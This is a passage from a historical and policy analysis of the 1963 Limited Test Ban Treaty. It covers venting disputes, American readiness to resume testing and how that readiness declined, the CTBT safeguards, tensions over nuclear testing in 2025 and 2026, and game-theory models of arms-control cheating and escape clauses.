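Both countries' underground tests continued to leak. On 18 December 1970, an American test in Nevada called Baneberry opened a 315-foot fissure some distance from the point above the device. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty 50 Years Later* (2013) reports that 86 workers were exposed to radiation and that Canadian authorities detected particles drifting over the border.

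By the mid-1970s the exchanges had become routine. In a January 1975 note, Washington reminded Moscow that it had raised concerns about 17 earlier explosions since 1963, according to *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State*. That note added two more explosions and another in December 1975 added three, for a total of at least 22.

| Explosions | Protest | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet: 12 September and 27 October 1973 | 21 March 1974 | 22 May 1974: Moscow was taking the "necessary measures" |
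| Soviet: 29 August and 2 November 1974 | 16 January 1975 | 12 March 1975: an oral reply that Washington found inadequate |
| Soviet: 23 August, 18 October and 21 October 1975 | 23 December 1975 | 13 April 1976: Moscow denied a violation |
| American: 3 January and 4 February 1976 | 13 April 1976 | The same day: an American diplomat replied that Washington complied scrupulously |

These protests came between two and six months after the explosions. Nobody was treating the leaks as an attempt to gain a lead, which would have required a faster response. In its note of January 1975, the United States asked Moscow to prevent a repetition and pointed out that proper precautions could contain the debris, but did not threaten to resume testing.

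In June 1975 an American official told the Soviet embassy that Washington expected Moscow both to take measures to contain its tests and to succeed (*Telegram 133038 From the Department of State*). The embassy replied in writing that Moscow had nothing to add (*Telegram 159191 From the Department of State*).

Washington also took care not to accuse Moscow directly of a violation. The State Department's *Telegram 92577 From the Department of State* explains that the American note of December 1975 instead called the leaks "inconsistent with the provisions" of the treaty. When Moscow replied with its list of American leaks, the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov said he hoped that unfounded claims would not get in the way of new arms agreements. The two governments were then completing a treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, so both would have lost something by pressing their complaints.

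They also kept most of the dispute private. A State Department document published by the National Security Archive describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". This agreement mattered more to Washington than to Moscow. Publicity would have encouraged criticism of nuclear testing in general, including the American underground programme.

Another reason for restraint was that the Americans wanted some leeway themselves. Digging canals or harbours with nuclear explosives would release debris, and a very strict reading of Article I could rule it out. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the acting secretary of state telling Dobrynin that the amount of debris that might escape was a central problem for Plowshare and that both countries should clarify their views.

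The United States eventually abandoned its public restraint. After a Soviet test on 25 February 1987, the State Department announced that debris had left Soviet territory and that explosions with this result "violate the Limited Test Ban Treaty". Papers Past's *Soviet N-test attacked* reports that officials would not say where they had found the debris or how much there was, because that would reveal how they had collected the intelligence. The public had to take the accusation on trust. The United States still did not return to atmospheric testing.

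The two governments thus tolerated small breaches of the treaty for more than two decades. Their protests did not stop the leaks, and they had no penalty between a diplomatic note and a return to atmospheric tests, which was far too drastic a response to a few particles over a border. But the leaks gave neither side the large explosions or high-altitude effects data that the treaty denied it. Ignoring them altogether might have weakened the rule, while treating each one as grounds to resume testing would have destroyed the agreement for very little military reason.

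### Tests by countries outside the treaty

China and France had not signed the treaty, so their atmospheric tests could not violate it, but those tests could still have given the United States or the Soviet Union a reason to withdraw. The Chiefs' phrase "deemed essential to our national security" was broad enough to cover a response to a Chinese weapon, and Kennedy told the Senate that the United States would be ready to resume testing "if the actions of others so require".

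Some officials had expected more trouble from France. McCone warned in July 1963 that if President Charles de Gaulle rejected the ban publicly, the negotiations "would go out the window". De Gaulle rejected it on 29 July, but the three powers still signed a week later. Pastore hoped the treaty might place a "moral inhibition" on China.

China exploded its first nuclear device, in the atmosphere, on 16 October 1964. Four days later Dobrynin met Secretary of State Rusk and suggested extending the ban to all environments, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1964). Rusk repeated that a wider ban would need effective verification, and Dobrynin gave the usual Soviet answer. China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980, and neither superpower used these tests as grounds for withdrawal.

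The United States had good reasons not to resume atmospheric testing. China was years away from having a large arsenal, and American atmospheric tests would not have slowed it down. The United States could learn about Chinese weapons by collecting debris from their tests, and could improve its own weapons by testing underground.

During the moratorium, French tests had given Moscow a reason to threaten a return to testing. After the treaty, Moscow kept to the ban even though France tested in the atmosphere over the Pacific from 1966 to 1974. Having a formal treaty probably helped, but legal underground testing probably mattered more, because Soviet laboratories no longer had to stand idle while a Western country tested.

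The Pentagon saw the French tests as an opportunity to collect the kind of data that American scientists could no longer get from their own atmospheric tests. The United States monitored the French tests with ground stations, satellites, ships and U-2 aircraft, according to the National Security Archive (2006). One Defense Department programme, code-named NICE DOG, collected information on weapons effects as well as on French capabilities.

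State Department officials objected in 1972 that the NICE DOG monitoring programme amounted to taking part in the French tests. The treaty forbids its parties to participate in banned explosions anywhere, so the programme may have been a violation. According to the National Security Archive, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled the officials and let the monitoring go ahead. The United States, which had reserved the right to resume tests if others broke the treaty, was thus willing to take some legal risks of its own.

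### A threat that nobody carried out

The Soviet Union never made the sudden return to atmospheric testing that the Joint Chiefs had feared. American readiness may have helped, since a country that broke the treaty could expect its rival to resume testing too within months. But there is usually little evidence that a threat has worked, and Moscow had other reasons to comply.

J. William Fulbright listed several of them in the Senate debate of September 1963. He thought the tests of 1961 and 1962 had convinced Soviet scientists that they were roughly level with the United States in many important areas. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the Soviet leaders, and they wanted to move resources from weapons to consumer goods. Signing had also brought them a bitter quarrel with China, which they would hardly have accepted for a treaty they meant to break. Opponents claimed that Moscow had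 broken 50 of its 52 agreements. Fulbright answered in the Congressional Record that many of these were minor, and that Moscow kept the treaties that served its interests.

The timing is also evidence against readiness being the main reason for Soviet restraint. The United States held its last full exercise in 1968, and the Soviet Union did not resume atmospheric testing in the years that followed. If the prospect of a prompt American response had been Moscow's main deterrent, the end of the exercises should have made resuming more tempting. Soviet planners might have believed that the Americans could restore their readiness quickly, but they could also get most of what they wanted from testing underground.

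## Checking and revising readiness, from 1965 to 2026

The exercises stopped after 1968 because the AEC and the Defense Department decided to spend less on Safeguard C and accept a slower return to atmospheric testing. This was the first of several revisions. In 1993 Congress barred further spending on readiness to test in the atmosphere, and President Bill Clinton promised instead to keep the country able to resume underground tests.

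### The cuts of October 1969

In October 1968 the planners revised the national readiness programme to put less weight on bombs dropped from aircraft and more on high-altitude tests of warheads for missile defence. These tests needed the rockets, launch pads and elaborate instruments that had always taken longest to prepare. A year later the two agencies cut the programme. The Atomic Energy Commission's summary of the official testimony, in its 1970 directive, gives both technical reasons and budget pressure as causes of the cut.

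The agencies cut contractor support by about half, keeping a minimum of key staff, and ended the joint exercises. They reduced the work of the instrumented aircraft. They kept the launch site on Kauai open but stopped maintaining the stock of rockets for sampling debris. Engineers would develop new instruments only as far as a prototype, and the government would order working sets once it decided to resume testing.

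The Air Force took over Johnston Island, where crews removed the launchers from the rocket pads and put them in storage. The AEC lent most of its buildings at Damon Tract, its operating base in Hawaii, to other agencies, including the Post Office, and kept the right to move back in. It got rid of vehicles, workshop equipment and construction machinery. If testing resumed, it would have to buy or borrow most of the equipment it needed.

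Planners now expected to carry out the first tests of new devices five to six months after the order. High-altitude tests for Spartan, a long-range interceptor missile, would take 12 to 14 months. Both times were about double the 1963 targets for similar tests. Officials acknowledged in testimony that the whole series would also take longer to complete, and that renewed testing might raise questions nobody had anticipated.

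Some of the organisation survived. The agencies scheduled a development launch of a Thor rocket from Johnston Island for September 1970, under a temporary task force much like that of 1962. The AEC also planned to use its radiation-measuring equipment to monitor seafood and drinking water at Bikini, where the United States had tested bombs in the 1950s. Like the eclipse flights, this gave some of the staff real work to do.

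The agencies made the cuts before they rewrote the plan. In September 1970 they were still revising the 1968 programme, which set a two-month reaction time for the earliest tests, and the AEC expected the next version to include the longer times. In effect, the planners were adjusting the standard to fit the budget. In his 1963 letter, Gilpatric had promised reaction times within "reasonable costs", which left room for such changes.

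### The Chiefs' status reports

In 1963, Hosmer wanted to know who would check that the government kept its promises. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did some of the checking themselves, in regular status reports to the defense secretary. Their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) describes the fifteenth report, which covered July 1975 to September 1976. Fifteen reports in 13 years is slightly more than one a year.

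The Chiefs rated support for Safeguard C adequate, but support for Safeguards A and B (underground testing and the laboratories) only marginally adequate. The government has withheld their finding on Safeguard D, but it was probably less favourable, because the Chiefs introduced it with the word "however".

They recommended more money for the weapons laboratories, which the Energy Research and Development Administration had taken over from the AEC. President Jimmy Carter's administration was also pursuing a complete test ban, and the Chiefs warned that such a ban would make Safeguards B and D more important. Without underground tests, the country would depend on the laboratories to keep its weapons in working order, and it would need better instruments to detect violations. In March 1977 the Chiefs had already complained that an "aggressive" underground programme was impossible until the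 National Security Council set up a clear procedure for approving tests.

The reports had some limits as audits. The Chiefs sent the fifteenth report on 19 July 1977, almost ten months after the end of the period it covered, so a problem from the beginning of that period was by then two years old. The Chiefs also belonged to the department that supplied much of the readiness programme, although their low marks for Safeguards A and B suggest they were willing to criticise.

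A bigger problem was that a rating of "adequate" depended on what each safeguard required. President Gerald Ford had relaxed Safeguard C in January 1976, midway through the reporting period. The Chiefs probably applied his new standard, and if so, their rating is no evidence that the country could still have met the 1963 targets.

### Ford's "basic capability" and the end of the money

Ford's version of Safeguard C required only "the basic capability" to resume atmospheric tests if the government considered it essential to national security. He removed the word "promptly", the reference to facilities and resources, and the explicit mention of a Soviet breach.

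The Congressional Research Service gives three reasons for the change. Advances from underground testing had made atmospheric tests less important, resuming them would probably have been unpopular, and staying ready to resume them promptly was expensive. A 1972 treaty had also restricted missile defences, which weakened the case for the high-altitude tests that planners had emphasised four years earlier.

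Congress finished the process in 1993, when the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1994 barred any spending to maintain the capability for atmospheric tests. House and Senate negotiators explained that the country no longer needed this capability. The Soviet Union, the only country the Chiefs had named in Safeguard C, had dissolved two years earlier.

### Retirement or neglect?

One can see these changes as sensibly retiring a capacity that had served its purpose. The Soviet Union had kept to the ban on atmospheric tests, apart from the leaks, and both countries had learned to do most of their work underground. Officials explained the 1969 cuts in testimony, a president changed the wording in 1976, and Congress ended the spending by law. Keeping rockets and launch pads ready forever, whatever happened to the threat, would have wasted a good deal of money.

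The other reading is that the promise gradually weakened, as the Chiefs had feared in 1963 when they warned of "euphoria in the West". Budget pressure was an acknowledged cause of the 1969 cuts. The Soviet Union was still building up its nuclear forces, and nothing in the testimony indicated that it had become less likely to break the treaty. Ford's new wording then matched the promise to a programme that had already shrunk. At each stage the government could truthfully report that it was meeting the current standard.

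The evidence suggests a different verdict for each date. The 1993 ban was a clear case of retirement, since Congress stated that the need had gone and the main adversary had gone too. In 1969 the agencies gave up speed mainly to save money, although their own witnesses said that the success of a new test series would depend largely on the time available for testing. Ford's decision had elements of both. It rested on a reasonable technical judgement, but "basic capability" was so vague that almost any remaining staff and equipment could satisfy it.

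The loss did little harm, because no president ever needed the capability. That does not prove the decision was right when officials made it, since they could not be sure that no president would need it.

The cuts also left the United States with some means of exploding a weapon in the atmosphere. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves 2020), written by an Air Force fellow at Los Alamos, describes a "demonstration of resolve" in which a B-2 bomber would drop an existing bomb over the open ocean. This would need few or no instruments, but it would face enormous political resistance, might require the United States to leave the LTBT, and lacks a suitable site. Between 1969 and 1993, the country mainly gave up the ability to learn much from an atmospheric explosion.

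### A ban that would expire

In 1978 Carter's negotiators considered building a return to testing into a treaty. Carter decided to propose a complete ban for a fixed period, after which the United States would resume tests for safety and reliability unless it found them unnecessary. This would have made resumption the default. The LTBT had no end date, so a government that wanted to test again had to decide to leave.

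The Chiefs still saw "significant military risks". They thought a three-year ban followed by testing would be less dangerous than a five-year ban with no assurance of testing. They also thought a safeguards programme that guaranteed resumption could offset some of the remaining risk. Their main worry, according to one of their staff papers, was that Soviet weapons designers could keep their skills through secret tests too small for American instruments to detect, while American designers lost theirs.

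But the Chiefs also pointed out a drawback of the arrangement they preferred. Supporters hoped a complete ban would discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In September 1978 the Chiefs questioned how much a ban of three to five years could discourage them when the United States had announced an option to resume testing. They doubted the benefit in any case, because they believed countries decided whether to build nuclear weapons based on their own vital interests. The negotiations did not produce a treaty.

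### The Senate writes the safeguards down

The Senate did approve two narrower treaties. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and a companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to peaceful nuclear explosions. The United States insisted on stronger verification before it would ratify them, so the Senate did not hold a final vote until 25 September 1990, when it approved both by 98 votes to 0.

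This time the senators put the safeguards into their own resolution instead of a presidential letter. Safeguard A now called for "effective and continuing" underground tests, instead of the "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" tests the Chiefs had asked for. Safeguard C used Ford's wording, and the senators split Safeguard D into separate promises on test monitoring and intelligence.

Steeves considers the 1990 safeguards still legally binding, but they have not proved very restrictive. The Senate said they should be "consistent with national interests and resources" and an important factor in spending decisions, which left later governments plenty of discretion. The Senate resolution might restrain a president, but it did not prevent Congress from stopping Safeguard A's underground tests in 1992 and cutting off the money for Safeguard C in 1993.

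### The safeguards everybody accepted

Clinton announced in 1995 that he would support a ban on all nuclear explosions, subject to six safeguards. He attached almost the same list when he sent the CTBT to the Senate in 1997. In Safeguard A, "stockpile stewardship" replaced underground tests. This programme of computer modelling and experiments was intended to keep weapons reliable without nuclear explosions. Other conditions covered the laboratories, monitoring, intelligence and a basic capability to resume the banned tests if the treaty no longer bound the United States.

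The sixth safeguard specified the steps for withdrawing from the treaty. Each year the secretaries of defense and energy, advised by the laboratory directors and military commanders, would have to certify that the country's weapons were safe and reliable. If they could not, they would tell the president whether tests were necessary and would have to include any minority views. A president who decided that tests were necessary would then consult the Senate and withdraw.

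This procedure was much clearer than anything in the 1963 safeguards. It named the officials, required written reasons and set an annual deadline. It dealt with doubts about American weapons but included no comparable process for judging whether another country had cheated.

In October 1999, the Senate adopted by unanimous consent an amendment making the six safeguards conditions of any approval of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would be "binding upon the President". Senator Biden had urged this and expected the conditions to bind later presidents too. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and led the opposition to the treaty, said, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards." General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that the Chiefs supported the treaty with the safeguards package.

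The safeguards had helped to secure the Chiefs' support, as they had in 1963, but this time the Senate rejected the treaty. Forty-eight senators voted for it, 51 voted against and one voted "present", when approval needed a two-thirds majority.

The difference was partly due to what the two treaties allowed. In 1963, a large programme of underground tests could reassure a senator who worried about American weapons. The opponents in 1999 doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without any tests or detect other countries' secret ones. A promise to stay able to resume testing resolved neither doubt, because resuming would mean giving up the treaty, so opponents could accept every safeguard and still vote against it.

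The safeguards' general wording also made them easy to accept. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2009 that people disagreed about whether the government had carried them out, largely because the texts lacked the details needed to measure progress. When President Barack Obama promised that year to try again for ratification, both sides claimed the record supported them.

Supporters could point to the $68.9 billion that Congress had appropriated for stockpile stewardship between fiscal 1996 and 2008, slightly more than presidents had requested. Opponents cited Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who said the country was suffering "a serious brain drain" of experienced weapons designers and technicians. They could also point out that one of the main types of instrument in the worldwide seismic network had been out of production for ten years and that the failure rate of another had tripled.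 The opponents' examples did not contradict the budget figures, since they concerned what the government could still do rather than how much it had spent.

### Readiness to test underground

The law that stopped American testing in 1992 barred underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless another state tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the prohibition, but Clinton did not resume testing. Since then, the American moratorium has depended on each president's policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), Donald Trump's administration in 2018 and Biden's in 2022 said they would continue it.

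In a directive of 3 November 1993, Clinton required the Energy Department to be able to conduct an underground test within two to three years of a decision to test. By comparison, in 1961, when skilled crews were already at hand, the first underground test followed Kennedy's order by about ten days. In 2003, Congress directed the department to shorten its reaction time to 18 months, in the defence act for fiscal 2004.

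That goal did not last, and the Congressional Research Service gives the present standard as 24 to 36 months. Since fiscal 2010 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, has paid for test readiness through its broader research programmes rather than a separate budget. In 2022 Biden's administration specified that the government must be able to explode an existing weapon, with limited measuring equipment, within 36 months. Even this standard assumes that officials can overcome current legal and regulatory barriers.

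| Year | Who set the standard | Tests covered | Readiness required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | The Joint Chiefs and Kennedy's administration | Atmospheric | First tests in about two to six months, depending on type |
| 1969–70 | The AEC and the Defense Department | Atmospheric | Five to six months for early device tests; 12 to 14 for high-altitude tests |
| 1976 | Ford | Atmospheric | A "basic capability", with no stated time |
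| 1993 | Congress | Atmospheric | None; no spending allowed |
| 1993 | Clinton | Underground | Two to three years |
| 2003 | Congress | Underground | 18 months |
| 2022 | Biden's administration | Underground | 36 months for a simple test |

The reasons for such a long reaction time are only partly technical. A 2012 National Academies study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that environmental, health and safety rules would cause more delay than restoring equipment. A president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency, but they protect people who live near the site. Las Vegas has grown considerably since the 1960s, and Steeves thinks even an underground test at the site would require long deliberation.

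Experience is harder to restore by order. At the height of the testing programme, about 4,000 people at Los Alamos and 7,000 at the Nevada site worked on it, but most of those with direct experience have since left. Steeves is particularly concerned about containment, which means keeping radioactive gas underground. Engineers have to find suitable rock, drill a hole that may be thousands of feet deep, lower the device and its instruments, and seal the hole with layers of sand, gravel and grout. They learned much of this by trial and error over hundreds of tests.

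Staff practise some of these skills in subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 by May 2024 and planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade. Crews practise handling plutonium and taking very fast measurements, but not containing a nuclear explosion, because subcritical experiments produce no nuclear yield. Containment specialists have worked on other events, including a series of experiments in Nevada between 2011 and 2019, often with guidance from retired colleagues.

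Barry Hannah, who had managed a Navy warhead programme, suggested a more demanding annual exercise in which a crew would prepare a shaft, lower a dummy device with its instruments and seal the hole. Hannah argued that this would preserve skills and show what equipment the country needed to keep. The exercise would resemble the air-drop exercises of the 1960s.

Without such an exercise, estimates of the reaction time are hard to check. Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada* reports that Drew Walter, a Pentagon official, said in 2020 that a test with minimal measurements would take only months. Steeves saw considerable doubt about how quickly, "or even if", the country could resume. Walter probably meant a quick explosion to show that a weapon works, and a new design would need far more preparation. But the 36-month standard also concerns a simple test,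 so differences in the kind of test do not fully explain the gap between the official figures.

*Chapter 602*, the US Code chapter on the nuclear stockpile, now requires the government to cover test readiness in a plan it updates every year. The plan gives Congress a regular account of readiness, as the Chiefs' reports gave the defense secretary, but that account still depends largely on the responsible agency's description of its own work.

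### Threats and preparations in 2025 and 2026

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and it was unclear whether Trump meant missiles, warheads or both. Within days the energy secretary said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions (Rusten 2026, *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*).

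On 5 November, while the matter was still unclear, President Vladimir Putin asked his ministries for proposals on possible preparations for nuclear tests, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders Preparations for Possible Nuclear Tests in Response to Trump* (2025). He said that Russia, which had revoked its ratification of the CTBT in 2023, had no plans to abandon its obligations under the treaty but would respond if the United States or another party tested.

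His defence minister, Andrei Belousov, recommended starting preparations at Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic site of the last Soviet test, in 1990. Kyiv Post's *Putin Orders Preparation for Possible Nuclear Tests After 35-Year Pause* quotes him as saying that forces and equipment there could conduct tests "in a short timeframe". He gave no number of months, so his claim cannot be compared with the American standard. He also had good reason to make Russia sound ready, whatever the condition of the site.

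China reaffirmed its moratorium and urged the United States to keep its own. American officials publicly disagreed about whether Russia and China were already testing. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the CIA had concluded that both countries had carried out tests with some nuclear yield. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, the new head of Strategic Command, had told a Senate hearing that neither had conducted a nuclear "explosive" test. They may have been using different definitions, since Cotton's claim could refer to extremely small yields.

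The American accusation became more specific on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", which means exploding the device in a large underground chamber to muffle the tremor, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The Chinese foreign ministry called the allegations "outright lies" and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume testing.

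The organisation that runs the CTBT's worldwide monitoring network could not settle the argument. Its instruments had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart that day, but it could not determine their cause from its data. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller. The CTBT provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but only after it enters into force, which requires ratification by several states, including the United States and China.

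All three countries keep programmes for resuming underground tests, according to Rusten. Satellite images published in 2023 showed new tunnels, roads or storage buildings at all three test sites. In Nevada, work in 2026 included an enlarged laboratory for subcritical experiments and a new access shaft. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) quotes Representative Susie Lee of Nevada saying the projects would support assessments of the weapons stockpile and ensure access to underground test facilities. The shaft could serve permitted experiments or help prepare for renewed nuclear explosions, and a satellite photograph cannot show which its owner intends.

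Members of Congress disagreed about whether to make a return to testing easier. Some Republican Senate offices considered a proposal to improve readiness for extremely low-yield explosive tests, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, but a Senate committee took up no amendments on testing. An amendment proposed in June 2026 set out a procedure for Congress to approve a president's proposal to test for technical reasons (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

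Many specialists think the United States would lose by being the first to resume nuclear testing. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that a return to testing would help Russia and China catch up, because the United States has more test data and better computers. Chatham House's *Russia and the US put nuclear testing back on the table* (2025) makes a similar argument, as do the experts Losey consulted in *Experts* (2025). Rusten thinks China would gain most because it has tested far less than the United States or Russia, but that it is unlikely to resume while they hold back.

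Others still want new data. Bolt (2026), in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear*, reported in November that Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, had called for tests to find out how well modern technology would survive a nuclear explosion. The LTBT still bans the high-altitude explosions that some of these effects tests need.

The United States has also tried to improve detection. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel and recorded the results with seismic, sound, electromagnetic and gas sensors to learn how to recognise a decoupled nuclear test. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. If the visits included Nevada and Lop Nur,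 China's test site, inspectors could look at preparations as well as possible tests. In 1962 Kennedy had wanted any new agreement to allow such inspections.

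## Weighing whether a way back strengthens an agreement

No president ever used Safeguard C, so the history of the LTBT cannot show whether a way back makes an agreement stronger. Research on the general problem in arms control and trade supports readiness under some conditions and gives good reasons to fear it under others.

### What readiness could add

Suppose two states agree to stop an activity and one secretly starts again. Its lead lasts until the other state notices, decides what to do and restarts its own programme. If the other state has stayed ready to restart, the lead is shorter and cheating is worth less. This reasoning fits *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), in which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin treated a country's military planning and its cooperation with enemies as parts of one policy.

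Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a model of the temptation to cheat. One state can arm in secret, and a second state rewards it for as long as it sees no cheating. The potential cheater will keep the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the second state detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together gain from the deal compared with its collapse. W is the value to the cheater of being newly armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, k is the cost of the secret work, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period. The left side is the reward the cheater risks losing, and the right side is what it hopes to gain. Success also counts on the left side because, in the model, a state cannot hide a finished weapon.

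The formula has no term for readiness, but readiness would affect at least two of its terms. If the second state can respond quickly, a new weapon gives the cheater less of an advantage, so W falls and the deal becomes easier to keep. But if the potential cheater also has standby crews and equipment, its secret work is more likely to succeed before anyone notices. That raises λ, and Coe and Vaynman find that a state able to arm quickly and reliably needs closer monitoring. When both sides stay ready, the two effects work in opposite directions.

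A way back may also persuade a doubtful government to join. The most detailed argument for this comes from trade policy. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) defines an escape clause as any provision that lets a country suspend its concessions without violating or ending the agreement. In the paper's model, two governments bargain over the penalty for using the clause, then repeatedly set tariffs under unpredictable pressure from domestic industries for protection. A government under severe pressure might otherwise cheat and end the agreement, but the clause lets it accept the penalty, protect its industry for a while and return to the rules.

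Rosendorff and Milner conclude that escape clauses make agreements both easier to reach and more durable. Governments bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time, so a way out lowers the stakes of the first negotiation. Their findings support a conjecture by Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal that states build more flexibility into agreements when the future is more uncertain. But the penalty for using the clause has to be moderate. If it is too high, a government in trouble will abandon the whole agreement, and if it is too low, governments will use the clause all the time.

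The comparison with the LTBT is only partly convincing. A nuclear test cannot be reversed the way a tariff increase can, because the government keeps what it learned. The treaty's withdrawal clause also ended a country's membership instead of suspending it. The uncertainty in the trade model comes from domestic politics, whereas the Chiefs mainly feared a foreign government.

The point about penalties carries over better. For a country that is unprepared to resume testing, lost time is part of the penalty for leaving. Readiness removes that part, and in Rosendorff and Milner's model, smaller penalties lead to more frequent exits. A readiness programme is therefore safer when leaving still carries other penalties. A return to atmospheric testing, for example, would have brought fallout and worldwide anger however well the crews had prepared.

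### What it could spoil

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, considered an extreme case in which every country has given up its nuclear weapons but remembers how to make them. He compared such a country with Switzerland, which did not really have an army but "could have one tomorrow if it decided today". One would need a schedule of how many weapons each government could produce, and how soon, to know who "had" the bomb.

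Schelling expected that in a world without nuclear weapons, perhaps a dozen governments would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans". In a crisis, each would have to assume that the others were already rearming. The first to finish a few weapons could attack its rivals' laboratories and stores of material, or demand that they stop work and admit its inspectors, so each government would want to start before the others. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote, and he doubted that such a world would be safer than one with some nuclear weapons.

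He also saw how readiness to rearm might make such a world more stable. Governments could announce that they would promptly rearm if another government did, which is close to the logic of Safeguard C. He suggested, only as a faint possibility, that governments in a crisis might agree to rearm together, up to small arsenals, under the inspectors who had been checking their disarmament.

The danger of a race to restart depends on what the first state to do so can do with its lead. In Schelling's example, a few weeks may be enough to stop anyone else from catching up. Under the LTBT, both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons, and a month's head start would have given one of them some test data but would not have let it prevent the other's tests. The restart race is therefore a weak objection to Safeguard C, but it is a much stronger one wherever an early lead grows by itself or lets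 the leader stop others from catching up.

Readiness can also look like a plan to break the agreement. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) quotes an earlier book by Schelling on the European mobilisations of 1914, which depended on railways and army reserves and were hard to stop once they had begun. A country took the same steps to prepare for war as to start one. Preparations for nuclear tests are similarly ambiguous. A government can reduce the alarm by announcing its preparations, as the United States did with its exercises in the 1960s. A rival has more reason to suspect a planned violation if it finds a new tunnel in a satellite photograph.

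Another objection is that a standing programme employs people who may want to use it. The atmospheric programme barely supports this fear, since the two agencies that ran it made the deep cuts of 1969 themselves. The fear applies better to underground testing under Safeguard A.

### Whether good inspection makes readiness unnecessary

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to upset it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, hostile aims alone do not prevent a deal. A state does not need to trust its rival if monitoring is good enough for it to see any cheating and respond.

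Coe and Vaynman go further, finding that if monitoring could be perfect and revealed no other secrets, two states could always make a deal, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. If the fast state cheated, the slow one would know at once and would respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. Signing would have left it no worse off militarily, and both states would have saved money in the meantime.

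This result assumes that stopping an activity does not make a state slower to resume it, so it does not show that readiness is unnecessary. The 1958 to 1961 moratorium is evidence against that assumption, because the United States dispersed its Pacific test organisation and had to rebuild it. A modest readiness programme can keep the assumption roughly true, but the model does not justify paying for a faster response than the country would have had without the treaty.

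Perfect monitoring also usually has side effects. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may learn how to attack it, or what other forces the country has. Coe and Vaynman call this a trade-off between transparency and security. A deal needs enough inspection to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the two states will not agree.

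Coe and Vaynman's most relevant example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept the specialists and planned to resume once other countries lifted their sanctions. With these specialists, Iraq could quickly succeed at cheating, so the United States needed very intrusive inspections to feel safe. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States never got the assurance it wanted and invaded in 2003.

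Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. The three cases together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how widespread the problem is, not how much of the spending it caused.

Readiness could worsen the trade-off between verification and secrecy. Standby equipment often sits near secret work that the treaty allows, so an inspector measuring how fast a country could resume would also learn a good deal about its permitted programme. The LTBT avoided this problem by allowing preparations and requiring no inspections, so each side had to estimate the other's reaction time from its own intelligence.

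### A break-even calculation

Simple arithmetic can show how these considerations compare in size. The complying side's delay is the detection lag plus the reaction time. Any time that its leaders spend arguing about a response adds to the delay as well, but readiness shortens only the reaction time. Suppose that *p* is the yearly chance of breakout, *m* is the number of months that readiness saves, *h* is the harm done by each month of delay and *c* is the yearly cost of readiness. Readiness pays if

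p × m × h > c

For an illustration from 1963, let *c* be $50 million, enough to cover the AEC's expected upkeep, a share of the build-up and some of the Defense Department's unpublished costs. Let the chance of breakout be 5 per cent a year. Let readiness save five months, roughly the difference between the eight months that the United States took in 1961–62 and its later three-month target for development tests. The break-even harm is then

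h = $50 million ÷ (0.05 × 5) = $200 million a month

The United States was spending about $50 billion a year on defence, or a little over $4 billion a month. Staying ready to resume testing was therefore worth the money if a month of unanswered Soviet testing would have done as much damage as losing about 5 per cent of that spending.

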